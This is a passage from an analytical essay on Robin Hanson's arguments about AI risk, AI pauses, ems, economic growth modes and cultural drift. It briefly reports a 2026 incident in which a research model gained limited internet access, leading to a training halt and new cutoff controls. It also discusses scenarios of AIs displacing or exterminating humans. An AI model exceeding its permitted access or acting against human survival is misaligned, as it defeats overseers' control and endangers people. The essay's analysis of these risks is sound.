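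Accepting that your grandchildren will think differently does not mean accepting that they may kill you. Another reader of the 2012 reply observed that human generations differ in their values, but the young rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate the old. When values change slowly, each generation also brings up the next, argues with it and usually keeps its own savings. Hanson accepts part of this. He wrote in April 2023 that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of "obsolete humans". In *This Time Is Always Different* he grants that AIs might kill their ancestors but calls it "hardly something to expect". That description would fit a risk of one in a thousand or of 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk would justify a great deal of caution.

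Carlsmith's most interesting objection is to the conclusion Hanson draws from the first premise. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix human values for good, but anyone would be glad of the process that produced their own values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering. Carlsmith thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of the changes after careful thought. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, abolition was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning drives most changes in values. If values will drift until people today would find the future worthless even after careful thought, that looks like a reason to exert more control over future humans as well as AIs.

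One of Hanson's defenders was more hopeful in the comments on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*. This commenter argued that drift is a separate problem from alignment, since values would keep drifting even if engineers solved alignment. But the commenter thought humanity might learn to judge which changes are desirable, and that with a billion years ahead, it could spend more than ten years trying.

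Resemblance to human writing also does not show that an AI shares human values. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* called language models "alien-brained imitators" that can switch from one character to its opposite. The commenter argued that raising children works because human brains limit what children learn from their upbringing, and today's AIs have no such brains. Another participant answered that children also learn by imperfect imitation, and that imitation seems to be working for language models so far. Both agreed, in effect, that the comparison with children settles little and that what matters is whether training can instil the values. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into a human economy to AIs that share human values. Hanson replies that people also resemble one another only roughly and still manage to live together under law, which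 is a sensible standard for strangers of similar strength.

Hanson is unusual in openly welcoming such successors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know how unwelcome a plan to let AIs take charge would be, but have nothing better to offer. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

### The cost of stopping

Hanson would need concrete evidence that AI is unusually dangerous before he agreed to a pause. He thinks that over the last few centuries people have often blocked big changes for fear of large losses, and that the regions where they succeeded have on average suffered for it. His favourite example is nuclear power. He says the public could picture it unusually vividly fifty years ago and "basically voted no". In the collection by Brin and colleagues, Zach Weissmueller, a producer at *Reason*, reports that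 48 American reactors went from breaking ground to producing power between 1967 and 1979, while the two newest, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took almost 17 years and more than $28 billion. Hanson argues that few people feared computers, so few restricted them, and they improved faster than anything else.

This history provides more evidence about the losses from waiting than about the danger of going ahead. Historians can measure what a region lost by refusing a technology because other regions adopted it, but a worldwide pause would leave no such comparison. The history also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

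Hanson thinks early safety work is likely to miss its target. In 2019 he asked AI Impacts to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He said that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and that a research field is worth building only shortly before someone needs it. He also worried that years of early alarms would teach the public to ignore a real one. In *Reason*'s May 2023 issue he applied the point to regulation, saying that future AIs may fail in new ways and need new controls, but "why try to design those now, so far in advance". Bailey (2023), the magazine's science correspondent, quoted him and agreed.

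The example of the year 1000 is persuasive because of the thousand-year gap, and it became much less persuasive once capable systems were on the market. Hanson still has an argument against a pause, because he thinks people learn about AI mostly by using it and would learn little during one. But the 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself would have remained available for study.

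He also expects a pause to become permanent. He knows of no committee that blocked a big change until it looked safe and then let it through. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this sort of worry baffling. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and that refusing to stop for that reason is like refusing to let someone put out the flames on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, points out that investment pays for much of AI's progress, and that investors who left during a pause might be slow to return.

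Hanson calls the powers needed for a worldwide pause "scary huge". Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes a proposal under which states would monitor high-performance chips at home, refuse to export them to countries that stayed out, and apply the kind of diplomatic pressure that supports nuclear treaties. In "Plan A", a more far-reaching scenario that Rodriguez and Cox summarise on the Effective Altruism Forum, governments use tradable permits for computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. They halt AI development in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top experts, and may extend the halt indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. An authority with these powers could be captured or abused, and Hanson is right to count this risk against a pause. How much it matters depends on the chance of disaster without a pause, which brings the argument back to the third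 premise.

### The debate with Jaan Tallinn

Weissmueller also hosted the May 2023 livestream in which Hanson and Tallinn debated the pause. Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* summarises Hanson's view that much anxiety about AI is a general "future fear" that could stop progress that would greatly benefit people. The magazine's announcement, *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, noted that the White House had already summoned the heads of leading AI companies and that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was taking early steps towards legislation.

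Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who fears the future. A reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* raised the same objection on behalf of Yudkowsky's supporters, many of whom welcome new technology in general but oppose AI for specific reasons.

Tallinn gave one of his reasons in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. He said that people at competing laboratories spoke sensibly about the need for care and coordination but never specified when. A company in a race can promise to slow down later and then keep postponing it. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a fixed threshold and period, like those in the letter.

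Hanson also has difficulty saying when to act. He advises waiting for concrete problems, and the signal he watches most closely is AI's share of the world's income, but that share could stay small while a dangerous system was still inside a laboratory. Tallinn's side has trouble saying when a pause should end. The letter called for developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Critics who think nobody can yet align such a system might never agree that developers had reached that point, which is how Hanson expects a temporary pause to become permanent.

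### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies have since paused voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

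Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

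Hanson's fear of a world authority does not apply to either decision, since nobody forced the companies to stop. His prediction that a pause would become permanent also fits them poorly. OpenAI resumed in less than two weeks, and a company that loses money and falls behind competitors while it waits has a strong reason to start again. OpenAI's halt followed his advice to wait for a concrete failure before responding. Anthropic's delay is closer to the early precaution he distrusts. His doubt about how much anyone learns while waiting applies to it, although the company can still study its existing models. His complaint about lost benefits applies to any pause, but over a few weeks the loss is small.

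The US government has also shown that a compulsory halt can end. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. But Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the episode and the government's wider testing programme describes a de facto licensing system, which is the kind of lasting control Hanson warns about.

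In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that if the leading firms voluntarily paused alone, the firms behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He thinks a company needs a lead to be able to take costly precautions. A company can pause briefly without raising most of Hanson's objections, but the AI Futures Project estimates that this would gain only days. A delay of years would also require competitors in several countries to stop, and if they refused, governments would need the powers that Hanson fears in order to force them.

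## Ems, economic growth and cultural drift

Hanson's warning against a pause assumes that the economy will keep growing if nobody interferes. For most of his career he took that for granted, and his work on ems describes how fast the economy could grow. In the last few years he has come to expect a decline lasting several centuries, unless AI or ems arrive in time to prevent it.

### How an em would be made

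To make an em, engineers would scan one person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections. The most likely method is to slice preserved tissue very thinly and photograph each slice, which would destroy the original brain. The engineers would also need a computer model of every type of brain cell, accurate enough to predict how a cell responds to incoming signals and changes as the person learns. They would then fill in the models with data from the scan and run them together on a very powerful computer. If the models were good enough, the em would remember the person's childhood and could do the person's job.

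Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks to build an em. Hanson compares the task to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer who doesn't understand the program can still write software that imitates the old machine and run the program on it unchanged.

Most of the economics in *The Age of Em* follows from how easily ems can be copied. A firm that needs a thousand lawyers could train one outstanding em and copy it a thousand times, so Hanson expects copies of a few hundred very productive people to do most of the work. Competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, as with other AI workers. In *AI is Acceleration*, a later blog post, he explains why people in rich countries have escaped subsistence wages so far. Over the past thousand years, humanity has learned to increase its wealth much faster, but its population can grow hardly any faster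 than before, so wealth per person has risen. Factories could make ems or AIs faster than the economy could grow, which would end that rise. A digital worker also needs far less to subsist than a human does.

Copying workers also removes the slowest step in growth, which is raising them. A firm can build a factory in a year or two, but its workers take about twenty years to grow up. If factories could make workers as well as machines, the economy could double as quickly as the factories could reproduce themselves and their staff. In the book, Hanson guesses that it would double every month or so.

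### Growth modes

He had already reached a similar figure from economic history. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three growth modes describe the record well and that each multiplied output by a few hundred. The first three rows below give his doubling times from the 2000 version, and the last row extends the pattern.

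| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The last row converts a doubling time of 6.3 years to about 2,300 days, then divides by 144 to get 16 days and by 246 to get about 9. The timing estimate is based on how much output grew in each mode. Growth by a factor of a few hundred takes about eight doublings, since 2⁸ is 256, and eight doublings of industry at full speed take about fifty years. Hanson concluded that a new mode might appear within a century, though he said the record only "weakly suggests" it.

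Two past transitions give two ratios, which is very little to extrapolate from. In a June 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson himself put the next doubling time anywhere between one month and four years. The six-year figure has also proved inaccurate. His fit treated industry as still accelerating and dated its full arrival to about 2020, yet by his own later count the world economy has doubled only every 24 years on average since 1980. Starting from 24 years, the same ratios give a next doubling time of five to nine weeks. They still imply an enormous acceleration, but only because they are greater than a hundred, so large that almost no mistake in the starting point would change that conclusion.

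The data are also poor. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists infer it largely from guesses about population. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built an elaborate model of his own, doubted that fancy mathematics gave more insight here than ordinary argument. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a rival interpretation in which growth follows one accelerating curve rather than separate modes, so the economy has doubled faster as it has grown. Taken literally, such a curve reaches infinite output on a particular date, so it must also fail at some point.

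AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight long-run growth patterns deserve. Population growth tends to fall as countries become rich, and doubling times much below ten to twenty years would need radical changes in fertility, unless machines could replace human labour. Ems would remove that limit, so Hanson's account of how they would work gives a better reason to expect fast growth than his growth curves do.

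However, ems may arrive too late to matter. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how each cell behaves. Language models became useful at office work without anyone scanning a brain, and engineers might learn enough from partly modelling brains to build brain-like AI before anyone finished an em. Hanson now usually writes about AIs and ems together. His wage and growth arguments also apply to AIs because they depend only on cheap copying, but his detailed predictions about em society apply less well because they assume workers with human personalities.

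### How cultures drift

The growth modes go from slow to very fast growth, and for years Hanson mocked science fiction in which technology stands still for centuries. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he admits that "the joke is on me". He now expects an economic decline to begin in about forty years, and he blames culture. *My Culture Posts*, his index, lists two posts from 2018, but he began posting regularly on the subject on 31 October 2023, and his main essay dates from April 2024. This again suggests that any long talk with O'Shaughnessy about drift took place in 2024 or later.

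Hanson became interested in cultural drift through falling births. He told Ivan that he had found about half a dozen cultural trends that all reduced births, and that he wanted to know why so many would go wrong together.

His answer starts from a standard idea in the study of cultural evolution. People copy most of what they do from those around them, and groups copy different things. A group with a harmful marriage custom or a bad way of storing grain shrinks and its neighbours absorb it, while a group with better customs grows and divides. Over many generations, the surviving customs work tolerably well, even if nobody knows why. Hanson stresses that selection has to prevent decay before it can improve customs, because customs also change at random and the surroundings keep changing.

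He thinks this worked well around 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant communities of about a thousand people each, and they were fairly self-sufficient and suspicious of change. War, famine and disease quickly hurt communities that made mistakes. The world economy doubled only about once every thousand years, so customs had plenty of time to adjust.

Nation states then merged the villages into perhaps one or two hundred national cultures by imposing common languages, schools and markets. Over the last century, those nations' elites became much alike. Because of wealth and peace, societies with bad customs rarely die. The economy also now doubles about fifty times as fast as in 1700. Since about 1900, people have also admired those who set out to change values, especially youth movements. Hanson's surveys suggest that the young win at least three-quarters of their conflicts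 with the old. He doubts that the young choose their causes by asking what would help a society last.

Rapid progress in technology does not refute this, because a firm can try a new machine without anyone's permission. Hanson worries about customs that people must share. His example is payment for organs, which only Iran allows. If the ban elsewhere is a mistake, nearly every country is making it, and a single country would have to persuade all the others to change. He compares this to biology, where members of a species must share certain features in order to breed, so those features improve mainly when one species outlasts another.

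Hanson's best evidence comes from firms. On The Jim Rutt Show, he argued that industries improve mostly because good companies replace bad ones, and that company cultures usually decay. Managers can fire people and could make a fortune by stopping the decay, but they mostly fail. Rutt, who had led two turnarounds, guessed that about a third succeed. National leaders have less power and weaker incentives to stop decay. The comparison makes cultural decay plausible, but societies can also learn from one another without dying, as countries did when they copied British industry. In *Our Big Oops* (February 2025), Hanson answers that people do copy the most admired elites, but the qualities they admire are drifting too.

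Hanson calls a way of life adaptive if it helps the people who follow it persist and multiply, which is different from calling it good. A commenter on *AI is Acceleration* objected that premodern cultures cannot have been adaptive, since modern culture replaced them. Hanson would reply that a culture can displace others for two centuries and still fail to replace its own members. His list of possible symptoms of drift, which includes drug addiction, mental illness and excessive regulation, is harder to defend. He also thinks a return to the habits of foragers may explain why people now have more leisure, travel and democracy. Almost any change could count as drift without a separate measure of what helps a society last, such as births.

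### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A stable population needs about 2.1 children per woman. If women in some country average 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. For every 100 people in the first generation, there are 67 in the second, 44 in the third and 30 in the fourth. Hanson says South Korea and Hong Kong have already fallen below 0.8 children per woman. At 0.8, the fourth generation would number about six.

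Most people in rich countries would defend the norms behind this, such as long schooling, late marriage, close attention to each child and equality between the sexes. A couple who wanted five children and started at twenty would give up income and status, because everyone around them lives differently.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* Hanson assumes that the world makes discoveries in proportion to the size of its economy. He supposes that the economy grows for another thirty years and then shrinks for ever, at the same pace as population. A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount in all its remaining future, so he asks how long a growing one would take to produce as much. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, the answer is

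*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

With *D* at 23.9 years and *H* at 60, *T* is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the recent pace. The table applies the formula to several levels of fertility, assuming thirty years per generation. The row for 1.40 continues the example above.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation still to come |
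|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |
| 1.40 | 51 years | 70 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |

Hanson pairs the 120-year figure with a fertility of 1.68, which is a small error if replacement is 2.1. His date for the population peak matters more. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after the interview, Ivan cites United Nations projections of a peak around 2080, which would add about 25 years to every row.

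Ivan thinks the link between people and ideas is the weakest part of the argument, and he is probably right. Hanson relies on models by Charles Jones in which new ideas come from people, so the stock of ideas stops growing as population shrinks. Jones wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, doubt that progress depends so heavily on population size now that universities and laboratories organise it. Boyd said that ten billion is a lot of people and that he would worry more at 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd was mistaken, probably because he didn't know the relevant economics.

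That reply is too quick, because only about one person in a thousand works in research, so a smaller population could keep up the number of researchers for a long time by training a larger share. Hanson's better answer is that governments and firms have tried for decades to encourage innovation, with little success. A reader of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* called the assumed link between population and innovation "obviously untrue", and a commenter who appears to be Hanson replied that the best models and data support it. They support some slowdown, but whether innovation would "grind to a halt", as Hanson puts it, depends on how low population falls and for how long.

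A commenter on the innovation post questioned whether a slowdown would be bad. The commenter argued that if half as many people make half as many discoveries a year, each discovery still comes after the same number of human lives, so nobody lives at a poorer stage of history than they would have without the slowdown. Hanson is more concerned with who comes after us.

### The groups that keep growing

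Hanson expects small religious communities with many children, particularly the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to replace the present civilisation. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, the Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, even though many left. Hanson now puts them at 400,000. If they doubled every twenty years, they would reach eight billion in just under three centuries. He compares them with the early Christians, who he says doubled at that rate for three hundred years inside the Roman Empire.

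The calculation assumes fourteen more doublings in a row. Hundreds of millions of Amish could not all live in small farming communities, and moving to cities would expose them to the habits that reduce births elsewhere. Ivan suggested a steadier outcome, in which strict communities keep raising children who drift into the mainstream and replenish it. Hanson answered that this lasts only while the mainstream is large and attractive. Once it had shrunk, he said, people who left a strict community would have no high-technology civilisation to join.

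Ivan's first reaction was that this sounded mild next to extinction. Hanson would miss open inquiry most, and he thinks democracy and gender equality are also at risk. Libraries would save some knowledge, but industry depends on skills that people keep only by using them. The new majority might also destroy whatever it found immoral. Its members would eventually become rich, merge their cultures and start to drift too.

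### Remedies and critics

Hanson has considered many ways out:

- Governments could pay parents enough to raise fertility and borrow the money, which he thinks would cost them nothing in the end. This would treat only the symptom, and he fears elites would reject the effects on schooling, careers and gender equality.
- Societies could tolerate or even subsidise ten or a hundred times as many new cults, in the hope that a few would last. Most groups of eccentrics fail because their children go off to college and join everyone else.
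- Businesses could run more of life, including government and child-rearing. His most extreme example is an orphanage that could sell its wards at eighteen, which he acknowledges the law forbids as slavery.
- Voters could adopt futarchy and give it a goal they regard as sacred, such as settling a million people in space or ending death from old age. A collapse would delay either goal, so markets would favour policies that prevented one.

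Hanson rejects a deliberate return to poverty and war, and thinks it would be very hard to split the world into isolated societies. In *The End of Culture*, written after February 2025, he settles on steering culture deliberately, which requires people to learn how cultures work, build more competent governments and value survival more. People would practise on company cultures. One problem with the futarchy plan is that few traders would tie up money for a century to bet on a space colony. Hanson partly blames the law, which stops foundations from reinvesting their income indefinitely and so removes the investors who would care most about the distant future.

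Ivan had the strange feeling that somebody had blocked every exit. Hanson explains this by saying that intolerance of foreign customs did little harm until the world's hundreds of thousands of cultures dwindled to a few.

Bryan Caplan, a close friend and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, has debated cultural drift with him at least twice. *Hanson-Caplan Dialogue on Cultural Drift* introduces a 25-minute conversation between them. One listener recalls Caplan saying in it that Hanson's writing gives the impression that everyone is doomed and that premodern cultures were better. The listener thought that in person Hanson argued only that there was some chance of disaster and that people should work on a defence, as they might against an asteroid. This milder claim is much easier to accept, and it is close to what Hanson told Ivan, which was that he is sure the problem deserves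 attention but unsure about most of the details.

Caplan has also long argued that parents work harder at raising children than they need to, because upbringing affects how children turn out less than people think. If he is right, births have fallen partly because of a mistake that couples could correct themselves. Hanson generally thinks that couples gain too little by departing from a shared norm. In *Hanson-Caplan*, Caplan linked a later conversation to his book *You Have No Right to Your Culture*, whose title suggests that he would dislike a government steering culture.

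### Whether AI would escape drift

In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* (August 2024), Hanson judged AI or ems the most likely cure but expected them to arrive too late, because he thought they were a long way off. If human-level AI arrives by the 2040s, as mainstream estimates now suggest, it will come before population peaks in either his projection or the United Nations'. Machines could then do the research that the missing people would have done, so the innovation pause would probably never happen.

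Hanson counts the deadline as another reason not to slow AI down. A ten-year pause would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the sixty to ninety years he estimates are left, which matters much only if AI would otherwise barely arrive in time. So people who think AI is far away, as Hanson does, have the most reason to worry about the delay.

More workers would not by themselves repair a culture. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (July 2024), Hanson asked how AIs and ems would fare on each of the conditions that once kept human customs workable. He was confident of an improvement only in selection, because subsistence wages would again make mistakes a threat to survival. Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, though groups might create some variety by handling the transition differently. Their surroundings would change even faster than ours. If they learned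 their values from people, they might also admire cultural activists as much as people do.

He also argued that alignment could make things worse, because if the law forces AIs to keep human values, their culture will follow human culture into decline. He calls this a neglected cost of AI safety work. He is more hopeful in the post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he says capitalism could keep AI cultures adaptive as long as people don't shield AIs from competition out of love or control their values out of fear.

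A commenter there asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. Markets would select AIs that earn enough to pay for more copies of themselves, and that process would not favour keeping people alive or comfortable. Hanson finds the fear of extermination inexplicable, but in the same August 2024 post he predicts that digital cultures would "quickly dominate the world". Stronger selection therefore makes it harder to defend his third premise, that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans.

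Drift also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's foom scenario. A commenter on *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* pointed out that an AI with its own goals would have to worry about whether its improved successors would share them. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky says, the AI might refuse to build successors, and foom would stall. But it might also solve alignment, or take the risk as human companies do.

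Another commenter imagined a future descended entirely from an AI housekeeper, full of spotless houses with nobody in them. Such a culture could be perfectly adaptive. Hanson partly answers this concern in his advice to Ivan. He thinks people can save only a few of the things they value, so they should choose those few, attach them to something that will survive, and push for the AI future they like best. But choosing what AIs inherit is a modest form of alignment, and it would require some of the control over AIs' values that he wants people to give up.
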